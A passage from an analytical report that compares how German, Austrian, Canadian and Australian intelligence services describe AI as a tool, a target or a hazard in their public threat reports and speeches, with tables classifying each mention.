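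The BfV also describes three court cases, and in its accounts none of the defendants was after AI. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court convicted a company director who had procured maritime goods for the Russian military, and a Hamburg court convicted five people over shipments of electronic components and laboratory supplies to Russia. Neither judgment was final when the report appeared. In the third case, Jian G. spied on dissidents and collected documents while working for a member of the European Parliament. The BfV considers this the most serious case of Chinese espionage in Germany so far.

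The espionage chapter does not identify any AI company as a target. In the closest case, the Russian group APT 28 broke into the email system of a German high-technology company and copied messages from its management. The BfV does not name the company or its field, though it mentions that defence firms and security authorities worked together to end the attack. Chinese hackers targeted IT service providers in sectors such as satellite communications and aerospace, probably to get into their customers' networks.

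In the espionage chapter, the BfV also warns about dependency, though not on AI. It fears that Chinese investment could make Germany dependent on China in ways Beijing could exploit. It cites the Dutch-Chinese chip maker Nexperia, whose case threatened European car makers with a chip shortage.

The report also describes an attack on 9 September 2025, when anarchists set fire to two electricity pylons in Berlin to harm companies in the Adlershof technology park. Tens of thousands of homes and businesses lost power for several days, and the outage affected ventilators in a nursing home. The attackers wrote that every high-technology business in the park helped to stabilise the system they oppose. The BfV does not mention AI in its account. Even if the attackers had singled out AI companies, the case would not count as AI as target, because they wanted to disrupt the companies, not acquire anything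 from them.

### Cyberattacks, disinformation and the intimidation of exiles

The BfV gives three reasons why cyberattacks on Germany are becoming more complex: advancing digitalisation, modern technological developments, and a new division of labour between states and the companies they hire. It mentions AI only in brackets, as an example of modern technological developments. This probably means that attackers use AI as a tool, but it could also mean that victims' own AI systems give attackers new openings, and the BfV does not clarify which.

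The following nine pages describe hackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea without mentioning AI, even where they explain why the hackers have become more effective. A 2021 Chinese law gives state hackers access to newly discovered software flaws before anyone can fix them. Chinese groups also hide behind hijacked home routers and other household devices. Russian hackers persuade victims to join a video call, then send a link that instead gives the hackers access to the victims' Microsoft accounts. APT 28 still succeeds with publicly available malware and brute-force attacks, which automatically try huge numbers of passwords.

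The Dutch reports showed the same combination of general statements about AI and specific attacks without it. But the BfV believes that many sophisticated Russian cyberattacks remain undetected, so its report cannot include them, whether or not they used AI. In 2025 the BfV also published a two-part paper on the methods, aims and organisation of state hackers, *BfV CYBER INSIGHT – Im Schatten des Cyberspace* ("In the shadow of cyberspace"). The BfV's summary of the paper does not mention AI.

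The BfV is more definite about disinformation. It writes that those who spread disinformation use AI-based techniques such as deepfakes to produce convincing fake images and sound, not just that they can, but it names no campaign in which this happened. The report's main example of disinformation is STORM-1516, a campaign active around the 2025 federal election that the German government officially attributed to Russia on 12 December 2025. It spread false articles and videos through websites that imitated real news outlets, and influencers with large followings passed them on. AI may well have produced some of the videos, but the BfV does not say so.

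The BfV also thinks that such operations often fail to reach the wide public they aim for, and mostly persuade people at the political fringes. If reaching people is the difficulty, better fakes would help these operations less than the warning about deepfakes suggests. Studies that try to measure the effects of AI propaganda directly are a better guide to those effects than the BfV's remark.

Transnational repression is a state's pursuit of its critics in other countries, for example by watching, threatening or kidnapping exiles. The BfV lists intimidation among the methods, "also digital, including use of AI", but does not say which states use AI for this or how. It then discusses Russia, China, Iran, Turkey, Vietnam and others, describing spyware, pressure on relatives and the refusal of passports, but not AI.

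The last passage on AI in the espionage chapter is a forecast in the part on Russia. The BfV says without qualification that deepfakes and the use of AI to create content and tools for cyberattacks will become more important for disinformation and influence. It adds, more cautiously, that advances in AI and quantum computing will probably ("dürften") increase the general danger from disinformation and influence. It does not explain how quantum computing would help spread disinformation.

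### Sorting the federal passages

| Page | What the BfV writes about AI | Case or general statement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | AI-generated far-right music is spreading and is quick and cheap to make | General observation | Tool |
| 232 | Islamists use AI for images, videos and deepfakes | General observation | Tool |
| 232–233 | Chatbots can approach people and lead them towards Islamism | General; partly a possibility | Tool |
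| 233 | An ISPK magazine assesses AI products | Named case | Tool |
| 334 | AI is a particular focus of foreign procurement attempts | General observation | Target |
| 342 | AI is among the technologies that reach the Chinese military | General observation | Target |
| 346 | AI-based developments contribute to more complex cyberattacks | General observation | Tool, probably |
| 362 | Disinformation actors use deepfakes | General observation | Tool |
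| 364 | Digital intimidation of exiles includes the use of AI | General observation | Tool |
| 377–378 | Deepfakes and AI-made content and attack tools will become more important | Forecast | Tool |

The last six rows are from the espionage chapter, and two are classed as target and four as tool. The recruiting chatbots on page 232 come closest to hazard in the table, because a chatbot conducts its own conversations and its operator may not know what it tells each person. But the BfV presents them as something Islamists use to recruit, and does not suggest that their operators have lost control of them.

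A word search of the German text can miss relevant passages or return irrelevant ones. The BfV writes "Deepfakes" in the chapter on Islamism but "Deep Fakes" in the espionage chapter, so a search for the single word misses both espionage passages on the subject. It also writes "künstliche Intelligenz" with a small *k* on page 334 and a capital on page 232, so a case-sensitive search for one form misses the other. In the chapter on left-wing extremism, a search for "autonom" finds references to the Autonome, a militant far-left scene, rather than to machines that act on their own.

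### The state reports

North Rhine-Westphalia's report covers AI at far greater length than the federal report. Its special chapter, "Artificial intelligence and the protection of the constitution: challenges in the digital age", fills pages 60 to 73 and comes before all the chapters on particular kinds of extremism. In the foreword, state interior minister Herbert Reul points out that AI has its own chapter for the first time.

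Reul's only example there is deepfakes, which he writes are shifting boundaries in once unimaginable ways and testing democracy. He does not say who makes them or describe a case. He does not mention AI when he discusses spying by Russia, China and Iran on the state's companies, laboratories and public offices. The foreword also welcomes a new state law, in force since April 2026, that gives the service more powers. Reul does not use deepfakes to justify the law, and parliament had already passed it, so there is less reason to suspect that his warning serves a request for powers than there is with Dobrindt's foreword to the federal report.

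Other states have also covered AI separately, Rhineland-Palatinate in a focus article on AI and extremism and Brandenburg in a special chapter on AI and disinformation. Both subjects fall mainly under the category of AI as a tool.

### Austria

Austria's domestic security service is the Directorate for State Protection and Intelligence (DSN), which works with nine state offices. DSN's *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* (2026) opens with three forewords, one by the interior minister and the head of public security, one by a state secretary, and one by the DSN's director, Sylvia Mayer. None mentions AI. The main technological concern in them is radicalisation on online platforms and encrypted messaging services. Mayer considers Islamist terrorism the greatest danger of 2025 and reports that Islamist acts rose by more than 40% from the year before.

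None of the headings in the table of contents mentions AI either, although several cover subjects where it could easily come up. The espionage chapter includes a section on cyberattack trends and figures. The part on protecting businesses has one section on Chinese joint ventures and another on start-ups and other innovative companies, which the DSN considers at increased risk. These would include AI start-ups. However, forewords and headings are a poor guide to the rest of a report, as with the Dutch AIVD's.

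Mayer's one remark relevant to AI as hazard is that algorithms help extremist content on the edge of legality to speed up radicalisation. The BfV similarly writes that the opaque algorithms of social networks follow what users consume and create echo chambers that encourage radicalisation. These remarks do not count as hazard, because neither service calls the algorithms AI and the companies that run the platforms can still change them or switch them off. They come closer to hazard than anything the BfV writes about deepfakes or chatbots, though, because the software contributes to harm without an extremist directing it.

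## The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's public reports

In its report on 2025, CSIS (2026) mentions AI in four passages, compared with six in the Dutch AIVD's report and ten in the German federal one. Two of the CSIS passages are about Canadian technology that other states want, one is about Russian propaganda and one is about the harassment of exiles. CSIS writes much more about how it protects companies and universities, and an AI firm would find that part of the report more useful.

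### Technology that other states want

CSIS names AI, quantum computing and biotechnology among the technologies that are crucial to Canada's economic security and national sovereignty. It writes that losing Canadian intellectual property in these areas weakens the economy, endangers national security and makes hostile actors more capable. It also describes the government's Sensitive Technology List, which covers eleven broad areas of technology, including AI. CSIS writes that it spent 2025 defending these industries against states that use business dealings and research partnerships to obtain "sensitive technologies, expertise, data, and other strategic resources".

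The Canadian wording is a little more helpful than that of the BfV, which did not specify what foreign states want when they pursue AI. "Expertise" and "data" would cover an AI company's staff and training data as well as its models. CSIS treats infrastructure separately and considers all ten sectors of Canada's critical infrastructure, including information and communications technology, valuable targets for espionage, sabotage and the theft of intellectual property. It does not mention the data centres that run AI models.

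As in Germany, the particular cases in the report do not involve AI. Russian buyers sought microelectronics, satellite communication technology and precision firearms in Canada in 2025. The only economic espionage trial in the report's calendar of the year is that of a former employee of the electricity company Hydro-Québec. The passages on AI therefore show what the Canadian government most wants to protect, which may differ from what foreign spies have tried to take.

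### Job advertisements and pitch competitions

In 2025 China's civilian and military intelligence services began using cover companies to advertise jobs on a growing number of online job sites, looking for Canadians with access to proprietary or classified information. Previously an intelligence officer had to pick out a promising person and approach them. Advertisements bring in many more people, who don't know they are applying to work for a hostile intelligence service. CSIS writes that the Chinese services exploit applicants' money troubles and career ambitions. Most applicants have no direct access to government secrets, but their CVs and personal details may lead the services to close contacts who do.

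The method grew out of an older one. In its report on 2023, CSIS (2024) repeated a warning, first published on social media, that Chinese intelligence services were recruiting Canadians through LinkedIn. CSIS does not connect the new advertisements with AI. A language model could write them and sort the replies, which is difficult when everyone is invited to apply, but this is speculation. Whether or not AI is involved, engineers at AI companies have the kind of proprietary knowledge the advertisements are meant to obtain.

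The report also reproduces a September 2025 alert about pitch competitions, in which start-ups present their ideas to win money or investment. Organisations affiliated with the Chinese government and Communist Party have held such competitions for years in Canada, the United States and elsewhere. Some require entrants to disclose details of their patents, finances and marketing plans, and the final prize may depend on setting up a company in China. The China Association for Science and Technology has run one every year since 2016 and has received more than 7,400 pitches, including 2,032 projects from 50 countries in 2024.

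The alert lists semiconductors, biomedicine, new energy and high-end manufacturing among the fields the organisers want, but not AI. It is still better evidence than most of the report because it relies partly on material the organisers have published, which outsiders can look up. It also describes a loss that no security system would detect, because the founders hand over the information themselves.

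### Propaganda, harassment and cyberattacks

According to CSIS, Russian state-linked actors often hide behind proxies, who spread the Kremlin's messages or produce variations on them with the help of "powerful new technologies" such as AI and social media. The aim is to weaken Canadian support for Ukraine. CSIS describes this as already happening, but its description would also fit a proxy who used only social media. CSIS names no campaign that used AI.

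The report's account of the April 2025 federal election does not mention AI either. CSIS chaired the task force that watched for interference, and a panel of senior officials concluded that none of the detected incidents materially affected the vote. That fits the view of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals agency, which thought it "very unlikely" that AI-enabled activity would fundamentally undermine Canadian democracy, according to The Record's *Canadian intelligence agency warns of threat AI poses to upcoming elections*.

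CSIS lists "targeted deepfakes" among the tactics that foreign states use against critics living in Canada, along with hacking, cyberbullying and doxing (publishing someone's private details online). The case it describes at length involved doxing with real documents rather than a deepfake. In July 2025, a group that security firms link to Iranian intelligence claimed to have hacked Iran International, a television channel critical of the Iranian government. The group then published the driving licence, residence card and passport details of a journalist living in Canada. Hundreds of violent threats followed within days, and the Iranian authorities harassed the journalist's family.

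In the chapter on violent extremism, CSIS lists "advanced and emerging technologies" among the conditions that encourage extremism, but does not say which. Much of the chapter is about people who radicalise online, including minors, who are involved in nearly one in ten of CSIS's terrorism investigations. It also covers a neo-Nazi propagandist known as "Dark Foreigner". In September 2025 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for terrorism offences that involved making graphic designs and videos. CSIS does not mention that AI could make such material faster and cheaper to produce, as the BfV warned.

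| Page | What CSIS writes about AI | Case or general statement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Russian proxies use AI to generate their own versions of Kremlin messages | General observation | Tool |
| 17 | Foreign states use targeted deepfakes against critics abroad | General observation | Tool |
| 26 | The loss of Canadian AI and other technology strengthens hostile actors | General observation | Target |
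| 27 | AI is on the list of sensitive technologies, which foreign states try to obtain | General observation | Target |

The most surprising gap is in the chapter on cyber security, which refers to "new technologies" but not to AI. The chapter covers the Chinese group Salt Typhoon, Russian military intelligence and ransomware gangs, and CSIS explains in it that the commercial sale of hacking tools has given more people the means to attack.

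On 30 November 2026, seven months after the report came out, the Canadian government announced that it had found unauthorised activity in its networks and suspected that the intruders had used AI, according to Digital Journal's *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026). Scripps News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026) reports that the intruders stole data and that Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that advances in AI are a growing threat to national security. The use of AI is still only a suspicion, but someone who had relied on the CSIS report to learn about cyber threats would have had no reason to expect an AI-enabled attack.

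### How CSIS protects firms and universities

Bill C-70, passed in 2024, gave CSIS more freedom to share what it knows. In the *Message from the Director* for the report on 2024, Dan Rogers, who became director that October, calls the bill the most significant update to the CSIS Act since 1984. He writes that it greatly increased the service's ability to work with people outside the federal government. CSIS had by then made 28 "resiliency disclosures" to such partners, including provincial governments and private industry organisations. The report on 2025 gives no new figure, so readers can't tell whether CSIS is using the power more often.

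Rogers described one specific warning in a speech on 13 November 2025, *The Canadian Security Intelligence Service Director's Annual Speech* (2025). He said that CSIS had told several Canadian companies that some would-be customers in Europe were front companies connected to Russian agents, and that the companies had acted immediately to stop the purchases. He did not say which legal power CSIS had used. A similar warning about an investor, customer or research partner might help an AI developer much more than general advice to be careful, because the developer could check the name against its own records.

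Most of what CSIS offers is general advice. It briefs universities, research associations and companies, and works with the Business Council of Canada and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce. It gives priority to firms involved in the government's defence industrial strategy, so that they can consider security from the design stage. In 2025 it published editions of a research security newsletter with the University of Alberta and the University of Ottawa. It also hosted a workshop for Secure Innovation, a programme through which the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand) advises technology firms.

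Two other measures can affect whether a project goes ahead:

- **Research funding.** CSIS reviews federal research funding for national security concerns under two government policies, one on research partnerships and one on sensitive technology and "affiliations of concern". A company that pays for its own AI research would not come under this check.
- **Foreign investment.** CSIS screened 1,106 notifications under the Investment Canada Act in 2025, compared with 1,010 in the 2022–23 financial year. It supplies intelligence and advice, and other parts of the government decide what to do about the investment.

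The figures measure CSIS's workload but not how well the checks work. CSIS does not report how many of the 1,106 notifications involved AI, how many raised concerns or how many investors the government turned away.

CSIS also argues for wider powers in the report. It wants to collect intelligence abroad on other states' diplomatic, military and economic intentions, which it can currently do only from inside Canada. It also supports a law to make electronic service providers help with lawful interception, giving the examples of terrorists planning an attack in a hotel room and an extremist who uses social media. Neither argument relies on AI, so there is little reason to suspect CSIS of exaggerating AI to obtain these powers. The government has since "strongly hinted" at an expanded mandate and billions in new funding, according to Global News' *CSIS foreign powers could help Canada navigate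 an unreliable U.S.*

### Earlier reports and the director's speech

AI was more prominent in the report on 2023 than in the report on 2025. The earlier report's contents page lists a section called "Focus on Cyber: Navigating AI Technologies", which begins on page 42. No heading in the later report mentions AI. In the report on 2023, Vanessa Lloyd, then in charge of operations, writes that technology and AI now give hostile states and violent extremists "capabilities never before thought possible". She adds that the spread of these technologies and the growing volume of data make intelligence harder to collect and analyse.

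CSIS released its next report, on 2024, on 18 June 2025 (CSIS, 2025). In his message, Rogers says generative AI and encryption can help Canada's economy grow but can also equip people who want to do harm. The *Message from the Director* in the report on 2025 does not mention AI, and gives more space to budget savings, foreign partnerships and workplace conduct.

The November 2025 speech came between the two messages and contains one sentence on AI. Rogers said, without giving an example, that advances in technology, including AI, "have increased the sophistication of foreign states and other actors". This claim is firmer than the one in his message that summer because it describes something that has already happened. It is also broader than the report that followed, where CSIS links hostile states' use of AI only to propaganda and deepfakes. He then said that foreign governments and companies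 under their jurisdiction hold more and more of Canadians' data, which hostile states could use against Canada. This is close to a concern about dependency, and many Canadians do give their data to foreign AI products, but Rogers was talking about data in general.

AI became far more capable over these years, so its lower profile probably does not mean CSIS became less worried. Officials may now see AI as an ordinary part of other threats and no longer think it needs its own section. They may also prefer to leave the technical side to CSE, which works closely with CSIS on cyber security.

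### The 2023 study for CSIS

In 2023, four master's students at the University of British Columbia wrote a study for CSIS, *Understanding National Security Threats Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. Xu, Qereshniku and colleagues reviewed about 150 publications and held 11 interviews, some with CSIS employees. They identified three existing threats that AI makes faster, larger or more sophisticated. They also recognised that AI worsens extremism and terrorism, but left both for later research.

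| AI-enabled threat in the study | In later CSIS reports |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, through faster discovery of software flaws and better-targeted phishing | The report on 2023 has a section on AI among its cyber pages; the cyber chapter on 2025 does not mention AI |
| Disinformation, through bots and deepfakes | The report on 2025 links AI to Russian propaganda |
| Misuse of open-source intelligence, as cheaper data and AI let more private actors gather information and make mistakes with it | Absent from the report on 2025 |
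| Extremism and terrorism (outside the study's scope) | Lloyd mentions violent extremists in the report on 2023; the report on 2025 does not link them to AI |

The matches only weakly confirm the study, because CSIS staff guided the project and the students relied on CSIS employees to validate their choice of threats. The three threats do not include the theft of Canadian AI, although half of the AI passages in the report on 2025 are about it.

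The students advised CSIS to seek a change in the law to allow different types of judicial order, since the system relied on one type of warrant. In 2025 CSIS obtained a production order and several other kinds of court order in addition to 100 warrants. The study may have had little to do with this, as CSIS held a public consultation on its law in the same year. The students also recommended working with organisations that develop AI. The report on 2025 describes many partnerships but does not identify any with an AI developer.

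### Whether CSIS treats AI as a hazard

CSIS does not treat AI as a hazard in itself in the report on 2025, the November 2025 speech or either of Rogers's messages. Searches of the report for "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot", "autonomous" and "loss of control" found no passage about a system acting outside human control. The closest wording is in the description of the Sensitive Technology List, where CSIS writes that the technologies themselves "could cause injury" to national security. The injury it describes is the weakening of Canadian or allied military and intelligence capabilities or the strengthening of an adversary's, so the danger depends on who has the technology.

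The students gave a legal reason for leaving this subject out. They wrote that "the threat is not AI itself", because under the CSIS Act the service investigates *activities* that may threaten Canada's security. These are espionage and sabotage, foreign interference, terrorism and violent extremism, and subversion. If a company carelessly lost control of an AI system, with no foreign state or extremist involved, the accident would be hard to fit under any of them. On this reading, CSIS could say nothing about the hazard even if its officials took it seriously.

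The law is probably only part of the explanation. The report on 2025 also covers the Integrated Threat Assessment Centre, which brings together experts from policing, intelligence and border security. The centre produces forecasts on subjects including technology and climate change. Climate change isn't caused by a hostile state, so the centre could presumably also assess the risk of losing control of AI, even when no adversary is involved.

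## The Australian threat assessments

Mike Burgess, ASIO's director-general, did not mention AI in his 2024 annual speech. He gave it three sentences in 2025 and mentioned it once in 2026, when he was talking about ASIO's own tools. He did not describe a case of anyone using AI against Australia in any of the three speeches. The 2025 speech is the most useful because Burgess released part of a classified forecast in it, so readers can check what ASIO expected of AI against his later statements.

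### What Burgess said about AI

Much of *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024* (Burgess, 2024) is about a foreign intelligence team that ASIO calls "the A-team", short for "Australia team". Its members pose as consultants, headhunters or academics on professional networking sites and offer thousands of dollars for reports on Australian politics, trade and defence. They can send hundreds of friend requests a day. Burgess told his audience to be suspicious of a "cut and paste" approach. ChatGPT had been public for over a year by then, and a language model could remove that warning sign by writing a different message to every target. Burgess did not mention this possibility, and searches of the speech for "AI", "artificial intelligence", "deepfake", "deep fake", "chatbot" and "algorithm" find nothing.

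The table covers the three annual speeches and one that Burgess gave in November 2025 at a conference of ASIC, the Australian corporate regulator.

| Speech | What Burgess said about AI | Observation or forecast | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Nothing | – | – |
| February 2025 | AI and growing pools of personal data will help foreign states spy and interfere | Forecast | Tool |
| February 2025 | AI will enable disinformation and deepfakes | Forecast | Tool |
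| February 2025 | "AI-fuelled algorithms" will help extremist material reach vulnerable adolescents | Forecast | None: companies run the algorithms |
| November 2025 (ASIC) | AI is one of the things making it easier for regimes to obtain the means of sabotage | Observation | Tool |
| June 2026 | ASIO is adopting AI | Observation | None: ASIO's own use |

Burgess's sentence about algorithms was the hardest to classify. He called the algorithms AI, which the Austrian and German services did not, and in his account they reach the adolescent without an extremist directing them. This is close to the category of AI as a hazard, but here too the companies that run the platforms still control the algorithms.

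News coverage made AI look more important than it was in the speech. Riley's article was headlined *ASIO chief warns AI tech is accelerating security challenges*, but Burgess had said that "rapid advances in technology" in general were accelerating almost every trend.

### The outlook to 2030

Burgess said ASIO has a Futures Team that combines classified intelligence with public sources and the views of outside experts. The team looks for broad trends and does not try to predict particular events. The overall forecast was that Australia's security environment would become "more dynamic, more diverse and more degraded" over the following five years.

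His forecast for espionage linked AI with personal data. A foreign service that has obtained millions of personal records can use AI to quickly find the few people worth approaching. On disinformation, he said that AI-made fakes could promote false stories, undermine factual information and erode trust in institutions. His forecast for radicalisation concerned a generation who have spent all their formative years online and are now reaching the age at which ASIO considers people most vulnerable. He said that if technology continued on its current path, they would find extremist material more easily, and it would also reach them without their looking for it.

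These forecasts would be very hard to prove wrong. Burgess said that AI "will" enable disinformation but gave no probability or indication of how much, so a single deepfake would be enough to fulfil the forecast.

He also defended ASIO's forecasting record, listing five earlier assessments and saying that ASIO had been right about all of them. One of these, putting the radicalisation of young Australians "on the national agenda", is not a forecast. Another is that the withdrawal from Afghanistan would have no immediate security implications for Australia but "could prove problematic in the medium term", and the second half of that could hardly have been wrong. The other three concern the growth of racist extremism, the growth of grievances and conspiracy beliefs, and spikes in political violence. Burgess conceded that the forecasts are not always right but gave no example of a wrong one,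 and outsiders cannot look for one because the originals are classified. None of the five is about technology, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of how well ASIO forecasts AI.

### The forecast sixteen months later

In the June 2026 speech, which Gunaratna reprints, Burgess recalled his prediction of a more dynamic, diverse and degraded environment by the end of the decade and added, "Unfortunately, we are already there." If the outlook was meant to describe 2030, ASIO was badly wrong about the timing, even if it was right about the conditions. "Degraded" also has no agreed threshold, so Burgess could decide for himself when Australia had reached it.

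The 2026 speech offers little support for the specific expectations about AI:

- **Disinformation.** Neither "disinformation" nor "deepfake" occurs in the speech. Burgess blamed social media for amplifying grievances and eroding trust in institutions, which was what he had expected AI-made fakes to do.
- **Radicalisation.** He said that people increasingly radicalise in weeks, often alone and often as minors. He blamed "strangers online" and did not mention algorithms. He had also described most of this as already happening in 2025, so it is not a new development that the forecast anticipated.
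- **Espionage.** A foreign spy posing as a consultant contacted an Australian with a security clearance online, paid for two reports on relations with Pacific countries, and then asked for inside information on AUKUS, the defence pact with Britain and the United States. This is the A-team's method from 2024, and nothing in Burgess's account requires AI.

The AUKUS case is also where the speech comes closest to describing AI as a target. The spy wanted to know about the technologies in the pact's second pillar, which include AI, but Burgess did not list them. The case does not count because a sentence must be about AI to be included.

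None of this shows that the forecast was wrong, since it runs to 2030 and the Bondi attack had made terrorism the main subject of the 2026 speech. Burgess also discussed AI between the two speeches, in a lecture at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, on 4 November 2025. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, he spoke of AI's potential to take online radicalisation and disinformation "to entirely new levels", so he was still describing a possibility nine months after the forecast. *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025), the institute's own summary, shortens this to "AI exacerbates disinformation", which presents the possibility as something already happening.

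SBS also reports a disinformation case from the lecture, in which ASIO found that some pro-Russian influencers in Australia had ties to a media organisation abroad that "almost certainly" takes direction from Russian intelligence. The British yardstick would put Burgess's estimative phrase at 95% or more. He used it about who directs the organisation, which ASIO could establish with ordinary intelligence work. It would be much harder to establish that AI had made a campaign more persuasive.

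### Hackers in critical networks

Cyber sabotage is the forecast that later events support best, and in 2025 Burgess made it without mentioning AI. His statements on it became steadily more serious:

| Date | What Burgess said about sabotage |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | One state is scanning water, transport and energy networks, but is not actively planning sabotage |
| February 2025 | Australia is "getting closer to the threshold for high-impact sabotage" |
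| November 2025 | Australia has reached that threshold |
| June 2026 | State hackers have compromised an infrastructure provider and are preparing for sabotage |

In the 2026 case, according to the text in Gunaratna, the hackers were mapping the provider's network and maintaining access so that they could cripple it when they chose. They had obtained login details and passwords for users of the network, including the IT staff who protected it. ASIO identified the intrusion, traced it to a state-sponsored group and was still helping the company remove it when Burgess spoke. He did not name the company or the state, but he said that one state leads this activity and that ASIO struggles to find a country in the region that this state's hackers have not compromised.

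Burgess did not say that AI played any part in the intrusion. Stolen passwords are among the oldest ways into a network, and someone who logs in as an IT administrator may not need sophisticated software. AI's speed is also less of an advantage in a slow operation. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence, said in Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss warns of active cyber threat to Aussie critical infrastructure* (2026) that effective attacks on infrastructure take time to prepare, so attackers have to enter the networks long before a conflict. AI could still have helped the hackers map the network or find the right accounts. ASIO may not know whether it did, or may not want to reveal how much it saw.

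At the ASIC conference, Burgess did link AI to sabotage, saying that advances in technology, including AI, and a growing online market in hacking tools were making it easier for regimes to obtain what they need. He was more worried about their intentions, because states had been building the capability for decades and had mostly used it to steal and meddle. He gave two Chinese groups as examples. Salt Typhoon broke into American telecommunications to spy, and Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure so that China could later disrupt it. Both have probed Australian networks. He also told the company directors present that 99% of security incidents involve a known weakness with a known fix. If AI helps attackers find unprotected systems faster, victims will have less time to apply those fixes. If the 99% figure is right, most victims don't need to fear an AI that discovers new flaws.

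Other Australian officials soon gave AI a larger role in their warnings. In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, called AI an "unprecedented" threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

### The price of stolen technology

In the ASIC speech, Burgess described several thefts from Australian companies and laboratories. State hackers took commercial information from a major exporter, which gave their country an advantage in contract negotiations. In another case, they stole the blueprints of an Australian invention, and cheap copies almost bankrupted the inventor. A visiting academic with ties to a foreign government broke into a restricted laboratory and filmed the inside. Burgess did not say what the invention was or what the laboratory worked on, so these cases do not show whether anyone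 has stolen Australian AI.

ASIO has also funded an estimate of what espionage costs Australia. None of the other services discussed so far put a price on espionage in their reports. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025), by Anthony Morgan and Alexandra Voce, estimates the cost at A$12.5 billion or more in the 2023–24 financial year. The losses it itemises, taken at their upper estimates, add up to about A$4.1 billion. The remaining two-thirds or so is mainly what government, businesses and universities spent on protecting themselves and responding, plus the cost of cyber incidents at federal agencies.

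The estimate for trade secrets and other intellectual property stolen from businesses through hacking is A$1.25 billion to A$1.9 billion. Morgan and Voce reached it in four steps:

1. They used a national business survey to estimate how many companies in each industry had lost or damaged data, equipment or intellectual property in a cyber incident.
2. They reduced the figure with a second survey, in which 2.5% of the small and medium-sized businesses that had been victims of cybercrime reported losing intellectual property.
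3. They estimated how many of the thefts were the work of states, using international figures from the American telecommunications company Verizon. For mining and utilities, the share of breaches that Verizon attributes to espionage is 55%.
4. They converted the result into lost profits.

The estimate is therefore an extrapolation from surveys, not a count of thefts that ASIO has investigated. Burgess rounded up the top of the range when he told the ASIC audience that cyber spies had stolen "an estimated two billion dollars" of secrets from Australian companies in a year. The Record's *Espionage costing Australia $8 billion each year, warns intelligence chief* similarly reports "nearly $2 billion".

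The figures are even less informative about AI companies. Mining accounts for A$1,386 million of the upper estimate, or 73%. Professional, scientific and technical services account for A$138 million, and information media and telecommunications for A$19 million. An AI developer would probably belong to one of these last two industries, but there is no separate figure for AI. The estimate also measures theft by lost profits, so a young AI company that makes a loss would add little or nothing to the total, even if a foreign state copied its most valuable model.

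The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) points out that the estimate focuses on commercial espionage in the private sector and excludes losses to national security and military technology. The estimate would therefore not include the theft of a military AI system. Morgan and Voce say their total is too low, because much espionage goes undetected and many of its worst effects cannot be valued in money.

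The opinion article *ASIO’s $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn’t add up* raises a different objection, that ASIO commissioned the research, supplied data for it and then used the result to justify its budget. This is a fair criticism of the larger part of the total, because Morgan and Voce do not itemise the protection and response costs and say the underlying data are sensitive or classified. It is less convincing for the estimate for thefts, because they publish their assumptions for that part and a reader can redo much of the calculation.

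### What a speech can show

Before Burgess, ASIO's leaders rarely spoke outside closed briefings. *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation on Warning Time in the Current Strategic Era* (Corera, Bassi and Taylor, 2025) counts three public speeches by Burgess in 2025 as of early November. The ASIC speech followed a week later. He made his firmest statement about AI in that period in the ASIC speech, so anyone who treats the annual speech as ASIO's full public view would miss it.

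A speech is useful because its cases are vivid. In 2024 Burgess recounted messages between an Australian he called Ian and "Sophy", who supposedly worked for a company called Data 31. She asked for information that was not available online, wanted to know whether Ian had contacts in government, and suggested that he not mention whom he was working for. Few people would hear about these messages if they appeared in a written report instead, but someone who remembers them from the speech may recognise a similar approach.

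The audience cannot check the cases Burgess describes, because he usually leaves out names, places and exact dates. The choice of cases also favours ASIO. Sutton notes in *From spy chief to sociologist* that the annual address normally includes a story of operational success.

In 2026 Burgess described what seemed a more representative sample, a week he said he had picked at random from his notebook. ASIO was then handling more than 40 priority terrorism cases, as well as a foreign state's campaign to force a man to return to his country of birth, Iran's arson attacks, the infrastructure hack and the approach over AUKUS. Burgess did not mention AI in describing any of them. If the week was typical, this is slight evidence that AI was not yet central to ASIO's largest cases. The evidence is slight because he chose the four examples from a longer list and could easily have left out a detail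 such as the use of AI when speaking to a general audience.

Written reports can be more exact about probability. In ASIO's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), the terrorism threat level PROBABLE means a greater than 50% chance. When Burgess complained in 2026 that PROBABLE understated the risk, he gave no figure, so listeners learned that the risk had risen but not by how much. He has never been even this precise about AI in an annual speech.

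### ONI and the question of hazard

The Office of National Intelligence (ONI) posts ASIO's annual speeches on its website, including Burgess's 2025 speech, so a search for ONI's view of AI can turn up ASIO's instead. ONI appears to have no regular public equivalent. The National Intelligence Community's *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), a notice on the Australian intelligence agencies' shared website, also only summarises the ASIO speech. It lists terrorism, sabotage, espionage and foreign interference, but not AI.

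ONI's own views are more likely to appear in its annual reports and its head's speeches. The public version of the 2024 Independent Intelligence Review is also relevant, but it covers how well the intelligence agencies are organised and prepared. Independent reviewers wrote it, so any statement in it about AI would be their judgement, not that of ONI or ASIO.

Burgess does not treat AI as a hazard in any of the three annual speeches or in the ASIC speech. The reason may be partly legal, as it was in Canada. In 2025 he organised his forecast around the seven kinds of threat the ASIO Act lets ASIO investigate: espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence, the promotion of communal violence, sabotage, attacks on the defence system, and serious threats to border integrity. An AI accident involving no adversary would not obviously fall under any of them. The Act does not stop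 him from discussing wider causes, though. In the same speech he named climate change as a reason people will keep leaving their homes.

Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, said in September 2026 that Australia lacks an early warning system for AI and that agencies should work with AI companies to identify risks early. But the danger she described, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026), was AI attacks on outdated technology, in which AI is a tool for attackers.

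## Threat assessments from the Nordic and Baltic services and New Zealand

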